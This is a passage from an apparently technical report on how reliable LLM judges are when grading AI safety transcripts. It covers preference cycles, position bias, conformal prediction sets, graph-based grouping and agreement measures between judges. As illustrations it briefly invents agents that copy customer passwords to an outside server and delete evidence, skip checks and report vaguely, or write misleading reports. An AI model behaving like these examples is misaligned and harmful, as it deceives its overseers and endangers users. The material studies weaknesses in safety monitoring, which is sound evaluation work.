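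The hard count doesn't measure how large a contradiction is. Suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so it should prefer A to C at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A preference of 51% is far from 94% but counts as transitive, while 49% counts as a violation. Xu and colleagues added a soft measure. For each pair, they predict the preference from the other two pairs and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between prediction and observation, which is zero when the two match. The average over the three pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The soft measure depends on the Bradley-Terry model fitting the judge's preferences, so an overconfident judge could score badly on it without producing a cycle.

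Position bias explained some of the cycles. Cycles were more common on instructions where swapping the order of a pair reversed the model's preference, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced them where all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order. Averaging slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably because its average was often close to 0.5, where small differences decide the result.

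Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, even though the verdicts were more accurate. A tester who chose between two prompts by their cycle rates alone could therefore pick the less accurate one.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no hard cycles among 20 models, but the ranking still depended on the choice of baseline. They produced 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in all of them. A safety tester who compares each new model only with last year's model has the same problem, because the ranking can depend on that choice of baseline.

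The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. With a correction for answer length, the tournament raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain that requires many more comparisons. A smaller version matches each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, so a model added to a leaderboard of 20 needs only about five opponents. Its results were nearly the same as those of the full tournament. Both versions spread the effect of each contradiction over many opponents, so that no single baseline decides the outcome, but neither removes the contradictions.

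### Contradictions that involve ties

A judge that may declare ties can find A equal to B and B equal to C but A worse than C. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count this as a violation of transitivity in *TrustJudge*, and such cases made up most of the violations in their tests. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, using the model's underlying probabilities to break ties reduced the violation rate from 15.2% to 4.4%. Those rates are for groups of four or five answers, so they are not comparable with the 25% for random triples.

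Ties like these can be reasonable. If three transcripts have true severities of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8 and the judge can't detect differences below 0.5, it will tie both neighbouring pairs and correctly rate the last transcript worse than the first. Brocai and Becker make the same argument about the six small judges in their study of school texts and essays. They recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed a judge's verdict, and every judge's rate of pure cycles was 0.0%. Contradictions with two ties and one clear verdict affected 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. Turning unstable verdicts into ties removes many cycles, so the judges might still produce some if ties weren't allowed.

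*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) introduced SAGE, a test suite that tests a judge for order effects, ties and cycles together. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

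SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdicts from the two orders conflict. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
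| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |

According to the abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each failed in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The detailed results support this figure for Gemini, but GPT-5-Chat's rate was much higher.

The number of changes needed is a poor measure of cycles, because every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an instability of 25.0% over 15 pairs requires 3.75 changes, which is 92% of the total. For GPT-5-Chat, the share is 98%. Most of the apparent logical incoherence is therefore sensitivity to order or random variation, which is already included in the instability rate.

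The researchers attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. This supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. Twenty graduate students also judged a sample of 50 questions, and their verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of the hard pairs, a lower rate than GPT-5-Chat's. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so that figure also includes disagreement between people.

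### A low average with many affected documents

A low average cycle rate can hide how many cases contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, took 30 articles from a collection called SummEval, each with summaries by eight systems. Four judges compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria: coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The results for coherence were:

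| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Worst document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

For every judge, at least 96% of triples were free of cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one cycle. Across all four criteria, the share of documents with a cycle reached 66.7%.

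Most of this gap arises because eight summaries form 56 triples, so each document has 56 chances to contain a cycle. If 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell at random, 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33.3% for Llama. For Mistral, the same calculation gives 90%, well above the 50.0% observed, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In its worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average and quite often 17, so Mistral's verdicts on that document were no more coherent than random ones.

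It is unclear how many of the cycles were noise. Gupta and Kumar call them sparse noise in one place and deny that they are random in another. Checking whether the same cycles appeared in each of the three repeats would have helped. The paper also doesn't describe swapping the order of the summaries, and a fixed order can hide cycles as well as cause them. If a judge always picked the summary shown first, and the software always showed the lower-numbered system first, the verdicts would form a perfect ranking unrelated to quality.

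The researchers tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Overall, the repaired rankings agreed with human rankings no better than rankings based on a simple count of wins. A low cycle rate also does not guarantee agreement with human rankings. Mistral's verdicts on coherence were 96% free of cycles, but its ranking of the eight systems had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking, which means that the two agreed on 15 of 28 pairs of systems.

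### Conformal prediction sets

Gupta and Kumar also had the judges score each summary from 1 to 5 and used conformal prediction to estimate how far the scores could be trusted. This method replaces a single score with a set of scores that should contain the human score with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Collect items that people have already scored, and have the judge score them too.
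2. For each item, calculate the error, which is the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score.
3. Sort the n errors and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. Call this error q̂.
4. For a new item, include every score within q̂ of the judge's score.

Suppose a tester has 19 transcripts with human scores and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1 and the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the judge was exactly right on ten transcripts, off by 1 on eight and off by 2 on one, the 18th smallest error is 1. When the judge gives a new transcript a 4, the set is {3, 4, 5}. The guarantee holds because the new transcript's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among all the errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th is at least 18 in 20. This requires the new transcript to come from the same source as the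 others, so scores for last year's model may give no valid guarantee for a new model that behaves differently. The 90% is an average over transcripts, and coverage can be much lower for the hard ones.

In the experiment, the sets reached their 90% target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, but many were too wide to be useful. The sets averaged about three scores for relevance and up to 4.99 of the five possible scores for fluency. A set of all five scores always includes the human score, so it doesn't help predict what that score is.

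Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of the set to decide which items people should check. Across 1,918 observations, width correlated at 0.58 with the judge's error. Much of that correlation comes from pooling the criteria, since fluency and consistency had wide sets and large errors. Within a single criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance.

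This follows from the formula, which gives every item with the same judge and criterion the same q̂, so the width varies only because the ends of the scale cut some sets short. If q̂ is 2, a score of 3 produces a set of all five scores, while a score of 5 produces {3, 4, 5}. Width then depends only on the judge's own score, so sending people the items with wide sets means sending them the items with middle scores. The paper also reports that different judges tend to give wide sets to the same documents, and interprets this as a sign that those documents are hard, but it may only mean that the judges gave them similar scores. Dividing each error by the spread of the judge's repeated scores would make the width reflect the judge's uncertainty about the individual item.

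### Evidence from safety material

All of these studies used general text, and none counted cycles in verdicts on agent transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used transcripts from safety tests in their realism comparisons, but every comparison paired an audit with a real session, so no three transcripts were all compared with one another. In *HarmProfile* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the more harmful of two replies to similar harmful requests, with ties allowed. Such verdicts could reveal cycles if they covered every pair within a set of replies.

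The closest available figures come from the safety questions in SAGE, where the judge chose the better of two chatbot answers. On the hard version, swapping the order of the answers produced conflicting verdicts on 22.8% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most stable judge, and on 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the 13 judges, reaching a consistent ranking took between 0.1 and 0.9 changes to the verdicts per question, beyond those needed to resolve the conflicts. This only roughly indicates how often cycles occurred, because it includes contradictions involving ties and misses any cycle that disappears once the conflicting pairs are settled.

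Counting cycles directly would take few queries. Ten transcripts form 45 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 90 queries. The ten transcripts also form 120 triples, and a judge choosing at random would make about 30 of them cyclic.

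## Grouping judgements with graphs

The rate of cyclic triples measures how often a judge contradicts itself. A tester can use a graph to find which transcripts the judge's verdicts still put in order, which the rate doesn't show. A graph is a set of items, drawn as points, with lines between some of them. In a preference graph, each line is an arrow from the transcript the judge found worse to the one it found less bad. In a similarity graph, the lines have no direction, and each one joins two transcripts the judge found alike, for example because they show the same behaviour or are equally severe.

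Researchers have tried preference graphs on chatbot answers, search results and decisions about who needs help most urgently. No published study appears to build either kind of graph from a judge's verdicts on safety transcripts, though one may exist. The closest work, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), measures how consistently judges apply six safety criteria, but not whether their verdicts on many transcripts are consistent with one another.

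### Sorting transcripts into tiers

Take the agents X, Y and Z from the previous section, which formed a cycle because each was worst on a different criterion. Add three more invented agents: V copies customer passwords to an outside server and deletes the evidence, W skips a check and mentions it only vaguely, and U does its job honestly. Suppose a judge compares all 15 pairs:

| Transcript | Judged worse than |
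|---|---|
| V | X, Y, Z, W, U |
| X | Y, W, U |
| Y | Z, W, U |
| Z | X, W, U |
| W | U |
| U | none |

Two transcripts are in the same strongly connected component if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other transcripts. Arrows lead from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, so these three form one component. No arrows lead back to V, and none lead from W or U to anything worse, so V, W and U are each in their own component.

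Replacing each component with a single point leaves a graph without cycles. If the judge has compared every pair, the result is always a single order of tiers, in this case V, then X, Y and Z together, then W, then U. The tester can say that V is the worst and that W and U are the least bad, but can't rank X, Y and Z against each other from these verdicts.

Kawashima and Sukegawa (2026), in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties*, show that every ranking that contradicts as few verdicts as possible keeps these tiers in the same order. Such rankings can therefore differ only in the order within a tier.

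### How one wrong arrow can merge everything

Suppose six other transcripts are numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (least bad), and the judge gets 14 of the 15 comparisons right. If its one mistake is to reverse 3 and 4, those two swap places and the graph still has six tiers. If it instead finds 6 worse than 1, the arrows form the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 1, and all six transcripts merge into one component. The graph then gives no ranking, although sorting the transcripts by number of wins (4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1) still gives nearly the right order.

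In an otherwise correct chain, a wrong arrow between two transcripts that aren't neighbours merges them with everything in between. The judge has more chances to make this mistake in a larger set. If each comparison of non-neighbours has a 5% chance of being wrong, six transcripts have 10 such pairs and a 40% chance of at least one error. Twenty transcripts have 171 such pairs, which makes an error almost certain. The error rate should be lower than 5% for comparisons between the best and worst transcripts, but those errors merge the most transcripts.

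Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026), in *BLITZRANK*, acknowledge this weakness in their method, which relies on components. They suggest, from indirect evidence in search results, that such collapses are rare with capable models.

### Keeping only well-supported arrows

Repeated queries make wrong arrows less likely. A tester could ask about each pair ten times, five in each order, and draw an arrow only if at least eight of the ten verdicts agree. If the verdicts are independent and equally accurate in both orders, the outcomes are:

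| Chance that one verdict is right | Right arrow | Wrong arrow | No arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 70% | 38% | 0.2% | 62% |
| 60% | 17% | 1.2% | 82% |

With one query per pair, a judge that is right 70% of the time would draw a wrong arrow 30% of the time. The 80% threshold nearly eliminates these errors, but it takes ten times as many queries and leaves most of the difficult pairs without an arrow.

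The missing arrows are often the ones the tester needs most. In the chain of six, the arrow between 1 and 6 is unnecessary because the steps in between already imply their order. But the direct arrow is the only route from 3 to 4, and neighbours are the pairs most likely to fall short of the threshold. Without that arrow, the tester doesn't know which of the two is worse, or whether they are equally bad.

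A threshold can also hide a real contradiction. If a judge finds X worse than Y, Y worse than Z and Z worse than X, each about 70% of the time, the threshold will remove most of these arrows, and the cycle with them. Raising the threshold can only break up components, so a graph may have no cycles only because it has few arrows. A tester should therefore report how many pairs have no arrow. Like a majority vote, a threshold does not correct bias.

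A tester can draw a tie as two arrows in opposite directions or leave it out. Kawashima and Sukegawa explain that leaving out exact ties can split the graph into smaller components, and that every best-fitting ranking still respects any arrow from one component to another. This isn't guaranteed if the tester also leaves out pairs that fall below a threshold, such as those split seven votes to three, because several of them together can outweigh an arrow that passed it.

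### Cyclic groups in real comparisons

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, drew ties as two-way arrows. Their main judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared seven chatbots' answers to each AlpacaEval question, in both orders and at temperature zero. If swapping the order changed the verdict, the researchers recorded a tie. On average, 67.96% of answers belonged to a component of three or more, not counting components in which every pair was tied.

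This figure is much higher than the cycle rates in the previous section because it counts every answer in a component, and one tie between the best and worst of seven answers is enough to put all seven in one, even if every other verdict fits a ranking. A judge that chose a random winner for each pair, and chose the same winner in both orders, would have about 96% of answers in such components. But a judge that always picked the answer shown first would have 0%, because every pair would be a tie and the measure ignores components made up entirely of ties. The paper's second measure, structural entropy, would identify such a judge, because it is 0 for a clean ranking and 1 for a judge that ties everything. Qwen2.5-Max scored 0.81.

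Yu and colleagues also used components to clean the data for training a smaller judge. Within each component, they reordered the answers by number of wins, then discarded the original verdicts that conflicted with the new order. This removed about 20% of the data. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the full data and on the cleaned data:

| | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
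| Answers in cyclic components | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| Structural entropy | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Agreement with human preferences | 66.5% | 67.1% |

Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect on consistency, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. The cleaned data made the judge much more consistent but barely improved its agreement with people. Allowing the judge to declare ties made its verdicts less consistent on all five sets of questions, which is a reason to test a tie option before relying on it.

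A tester also needs to know whether the items in a component are alike or whether an error has joined very different ones. Agrawal and colleagues examined this for search results. Their method has a model rank 10 or 20 documents at a time, adds the rankings to a graph as arrows and infers further comparisons by following chains of arrows. Documents in the same component share a tier. The method ranked documents almost as well as ordinary pairwise comparison, and the model had to read only about an eighth as much text.

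Agrawal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge to rank 100 documents for each of 43 searches. Most documents ended up in components of their own. When several documents shared a component, the standard deviation of their scores on a common keyword-matching formula was about 40% lower than in equally large groups of neighbouring documents. The researchers conclude that documents in a cycle really are similar.

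The evidence for this is limited. The formula measures how well a document's words match the search, which is only a rough guide to how useful the document is. The analysis also covers only one model and one dataset. Components with at least two documents grew from an average of 3.7 documents to 6.0 when the model saw 20 documents at a time instead of 10. The researchers suggest that models lose track of items in the middle of a long list. If so, some of the grouping comes from the difficulty of the task rather than the similarity of the documents. A safety judge comparing two very long transcripts could have the same problem.

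Inferring comparisons from chains saves queries but hides contradictions. If the judge rates A worse than B and B worse than C, the tester infers that A is worse than C without running that comparison, and so never learns whether the judge would have rated C worse than A.

### The fewest verdicts to reverse

Reversing a few arrows may be enough to remove every cycle from a large component. In the chain of six, reversing the arrow from 6 to 1 restores the whole ranking. The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal or reversal leaves no cycles. For the chain, it contains one of the 15 arrows, so a ranking can agree with the other 14, or 93%. The graph with V, X, Y, Z, W and U also needs one reversal, although its largest component has three transcripts instead of six.

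The share of arrows to reverse cannot exceed 50%, because if a ranking contradicts more than half of the arrows, the reverse ranking contradicts fewer than half. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used this share to measure how consistently language models chose between names. The share was about 28% for the two most inconsistent wordings of the question, one of which asked which name the model would "personally endorse". The paper compares its results with 50 graphs whose arrows point in random directions. This comparison is necessary because even in a random graph, some ranking will fit more than half of the arrows.

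If a correct ranking exists, the size of the minimum feedback arc set is also a lower limit on the number of wrong verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* makes this argument for a related measure, the fewest verdicts that would have to change to fit a ranking with ties. Across its 13 judges, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on 599 questions with known answers. Counting the verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places did just as well, at 0.89. The limit can also be far below the true number of errors, since a consistently wrong judge would need no reversals.

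Cycles can also help locate the error. In the chain of six, the wrong arrow belongs to all four cyclic triples, and no other arrow belongs to more than one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses this pattern to filter random errors out of preferences that AI models provide as training data. Its mathematical argument assumes independent errors, and it treats systematic bias as a separate problem. The method works best on errors between distant items. An error between neighbours in an otherwise correct chain creates no cycle, so the method cannot detect it.

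Finding the smallest set is slow for large graphs. Kawashima and Sukegawa note that a closely related problem, finding the ranking closest to a collection of rankings, is NP-hard even when the collection has only four, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Strongly connected components help because software can work on each one separately. A component of eight transcripts has only 40,320 possible orders, few enough to check them all. For bigger components, software has to approximate the answer.

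### Circular triads in triage

A quicker measure is the coefficient of consistency, which statisticians introduced in 1940. It is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of cyclic triples, or circular triads, and T_max is the largest number possible. With n transcripts, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A perfect ranking has a ζ of 1. For six transcripts T_max is 8, so the chain with one wrong arrow, which has four cyclic triples, has a ζ of 0.5.

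Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, applied this measure to high-stakes decisions about which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients a hospital should see first. The judges were three small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. For each of four datasets, the researchers collected verdicts on a random 40% of pairs and turned them into a ranking. They then repeated this with a new sample and measured how similar the two rankings were.

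Llama was the most logically consistent judge, with the highest ζ on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar between runs on all four. Qwen also had the lowest ζ on three of them. It may have produced many of the same contradictions each time, as a judge with several fixed criteria would, but the paper didn't test this. The two cases were also shown in random order, so position bias may have contributed to the cycles.

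Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both properties. They say a low ζ means that the comparisons are inconsistent and more data won't help, while a high ζ with unstable rankings means that the tester needs more comparisons. The second claim is sound, but more data can help even when ζ is low. If cycles come from noise, repeating the same comparisons and taking the majority answer reduces them. Even without repeats, more comparisons can make the ranking more stable. In the paper's simulations with ζ fixed at 0.5, the correlation between rankings from two runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100.

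The paper also reports that the rate of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced items, the rate falls towards zero, so the paper concludes that the judges' noise has a different structure. But the smaller sets were random samples from the larger ones, and for any judge, a random sample has roughly the same expected rate of cyclic triples as the full set. The result is therefore weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model.

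A tester can estimate the rate from a sample of pairs. With 100 transcripts, comparing a random 40% of pairs takes about 1,980 queries and covers all three pairs in about 10,300 triples, which is plenty for an estimate.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The coefficient of consistency treats a 51% preference like a 99% one. The Hodge decomposition uses the strength of each preference and divides the judge's verdicts into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes round in cycles. It works as follows:

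1. For each pair, calculate the log-odds of the judge's preference from repeated queries.
2. Give each transcript a score so that the differences between scores match the log-odds as closely as possible, using least squares. If every pair counts equally, a transcript's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others divided by the number of transcripts.
3. Subtract these differences from the log-odds. What remains is the cyclic part.

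The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their squares add up to the total, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Dividing the squared differences from step 2 by the squared log-odds gives the share that the ranking explains. For the server agents A, B and C from earlier, the results would be:

| Odds, C worse than A | Odds, A worse than B | Odds, C worse than B | Share explained by a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
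| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 100% |
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 33% |
| 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0% |

In the third row, the log-odds are 0.69, 0.69 and 0. The scores are 0.23 for C, 0 for A and −0.23 for B, so the differences are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.46. Their squares add up to 0.32, a third of the 0.96 total. Only the last row contains a cycle, but the decomposition also shows that the judge's preference between C and B in the third row is weaker than its other two preferences imply.

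The method works less well with one yes-or-no verdict per pair. If a tester codes each verdict as +1 or −1, even a perfect ranking of six transcripts explains only 78% of the total, because the scores imply a gap between transcripts 1 and 6 that is five times the gap between neighbours, while every verdict has the same size. Pokharel and colleagues describe ζ as a summary of the cyclic part and claim that this part is negligible when ζ is close to 1, which isn't quite true for single verdicts coded this way.

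A third part, called the harmonic part, can appear if some pairs are never compared. Suppose a judge finds A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than D and D worse than A, and the tester never asks about A and C or B and D. The verdicts form a cycle, but the count of cyclic triples would be zero because no three transcripts have all been compared with one another. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) removes the harmonic part by estimating a preference for every pair, including pairs that nobody compared.

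### Grouping transcripts by similarity

A tester may care more about how many different problems the transcripts contain than about their order. If a judge has flagged 40 transcripts, the developer will want to know whether they show one kind of misbehaviour or ten. The tester can use the judge to compare every pair of transcripts, and link two transcripts if the judge classifies their main behaviour as the same.

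These verdicts can also contradict one another. If the judge says A is like B and B is like C, but A is unlike C, no grouping agrees with all three verdicts. As with cycles, the rate of these broken triangles has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a judge links a share s of pairs at random, a triangle is broken with probability 3s²(1 − s), which is 37.5% when s is 50% and 2.7% when s is 10%.

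A broken triangle may also mean that the question was badly chosen. If transcript A contains a lie, C contains an unauthorised deletion and B contains both, the judge could reasonably call B similar to both A and C, but A and C different. Asking about each transcript's main behaviour makes this less likely. Asking whether transcripts are "equally severe" can also break triangles, because small unnoticed differences add up, as they did with ties in the previous section.

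The simplest way to form groups is to put any two linked transcripts together, but this has the same weakness as strongly connected components. Suppose six transcripts form two true groups of three. If the judge wrongly links a transcript in one group to a transcript in the other, all six merge into one group. Correlation clustering avoids this by choosing the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts, counting every "different" verdict within a group and every "same" verdict between groups. In this example, one group of six would contradict eight verdicts and two groups of three would contradict only one, so it keeps the two groups. The tester doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance. As with feedback arc sets, the best answer is hard to find for large graphs, and software usually approximates it.

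Spectral clustering is more suitable when the links have different strengths, such as the share of repeated queries on which the judge answered "same". It gives each transcript i a number xᵢ and looks for numbers that keep

Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

small, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j and the sum runs over all pairs. The numbers have to average zero and have a fixed overall size, because otherwise giving every transcript the same number would be the best answer. Strongly linked transcripts end up with similar numbers.

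If the links are 0.9 within each group of three and 0.1 between the groups, the best numbers are equal within each group and have opposite signs in the two groups. The calculation uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which for this graph are 0, 0.6 and four values of 3.0. The number of small eigenvalues suggests the number of groups, here two. The number of groups is harder to choose when there is no clear gap between small and large eigenvalues. Neither method shows which group is worse.

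### Grouping a judge's answers by meaning

The same idea can measure a judge's uncertainty about a single transcript. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of the judge's answers, because a judge that writes out its reasons will rarely use the same words twice. The tester queries the judge several times at a temperature above zero and has a language model check each pair of answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The entropy formula from the section on repeated queries then measures how widely the answers are spread across groups.

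Suppose a judge grades the log-file transcript ten times. Six answers call it deceptive because of the misleading report in message 19, three call it deceptive because of the deletion in message 14, and one finds nothing wrong. The labels have an entropy of 0.47 bits, since nine out of ten are the same. Grouping the answers by meaning gives an entropy of 1.30 bits, because the judge is much less certain why the transcript is deceptive than whether it is. If all ten answers were worded differently and the tester treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Shergadwala's study at Workday used a simpler version of this idea, grouping the evidence behind each verdict.

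Whether two answers mean the same thing is often a matter of degree, and the model that compares them can match A with B and B with C but not A with C. The number of groups may then depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. Graph-based versions avoid this by giving each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and estimating the number of distinct meanings without sorting the answers into groups. One version divides each similarity by the total for its row, counting an answer's similarity to itself as 1, and uses the sum of the resulting matrix's positive eigenvalues as the estimate. The estimate is 1 for identical answers, 10 for ten unrelated answers, and about 1.9 for six answers with the same links as the two groups of three above.

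Researchers developed semantic entropy mainly to detect made-up answers to factual questions, where an answer is usually short and makes one claim. A judge's justification often makes several claims. Two justifications might agree that message 19 is misleading but disagree about whether the agent intended to deceive, and the tester has to decide whether they count as having the same meaning. The tester could extract the main reason from each justification and compare those reasons instead.

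## Agreement between different judges

Two judges can each be consistent and still disagree. One might label the log-file agent deceptive on every query while another always labels it honest. If a developer grades one model with the first judge and the next model with the second, the scores will change even if the models behave identically. Two institutes that test the same model with different judges may also publish conflicting results. A tester can measure how often judges disagree, but the same verdicts can show high agreement on one measure and low agreement on another.

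### Measuring agreement on rare behaviour

The two judges from the first section each flagged 5% of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive and agreed on 94% of the transcripts. Cohen's kappa was only 0.37, because they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance. Chance agreement is higher when the flagged behaviour is rarer, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Here, one more disagreement per 1,000 transcripts lowers kappa by about 0.01, roughly five times as much as it would if each judge flagged half of the transcripts.

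The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a measure called AC1 that doesn't fall in this way. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

chance = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average share of transcripts that the two judges flag. The idea is that graders guess only on transcripts they find hard, and that hard transcripts must be few if nearly all verdicts carry the same label. With π = 0.05, chance agreement is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, and

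AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement between judges on the same transcript and D_e is the disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example, D_o is 6% and D_e is 9.5%, so alpha is 0.37, the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more than two judges, with missing verdicts and with scores. If it counts squared differences, a 6 against a 7 adds 1 to the disagreement and a 1 against a 10 adds 81. A negative alpha means that the judges disagree more than randomly paired verdicts would.

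Two further pairs of judges show how differently these measures behave:

| Judges | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag 5%, with 20 flags in common | 94% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Both flag 5% at random | 90.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One flags 5%, the other never flags | 95% | 0 | −0.03 | 0.95 |

AC1 roughly measures whether two judges would give a typical transcript the same label, while kappa and alpha measure whether the judges flag the same transcripts. Flagging the same transcripts matters more in an audit for rare misbehaviour, and a judge that never flags anything gets the highest AC1 in the table. A tester can also report agreement separately for each label. The first two judges gave 100 flags in total, 40 of them on transcripts that both flagged, so their agreement on flags is 40%. Their agreement on unflagged transcripts is 97%.

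### Six judges and six safety criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026) measured agreement between different judges on safety material. The National Research Council of Canada ran the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The study used single replies from a chatbot, not agent transcripts, and had no human labels to check the verdicts against.

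The researchers took prompts from an existing safety test set and adapted them to different countries and cultures. One group of 300 asked for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether someone should get a loan. The other group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o mini answered all of them. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply:

- Did the model refuse?
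- Is the reply safe?
- Is it helpful?
- Does it explain its decision?
- Does it give enough warnings?
- Does it handle cultural details appropriately?

The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Cohere's Command A, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two Google models (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and GPT-4o mini, which had also written the replies. On the English replies, they agreed with each other as follows:

| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: alpha |
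|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

Agreement on helpfulness was about 90% in both the advice group and the violence and crime group, but alpha was 0.19 in the first and 0.78 in the second. Nearly all the advice replies got the same label, so the judges would have agreed on most of them by chance. The judges agreed most on whether the model had refused a harmful request, which a reader can usually see from the text. They agreed least on cultural sensitivity in the violence and crime group and on safety in the advice group.

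Much of the disagreement about safe advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated areas. Averaged over all six languages, it agreed with the other judges on only 45% of replies. The published averages imply that the other five agreed with one another about 93% of the time. But their average kappa was only about 0.07, so they agreed because they called nearly everything safe, and they rarely labelled the same replies unsafe.

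Of the judges, Haiku may have followed its instructions most closely. The rubric's examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". In one reply, GPT-4o mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence, with no disclaimer. Gemini labeled the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the unsafe label. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku on most of the advice, and without human labels nobody can tell how often that would have been a mistake.

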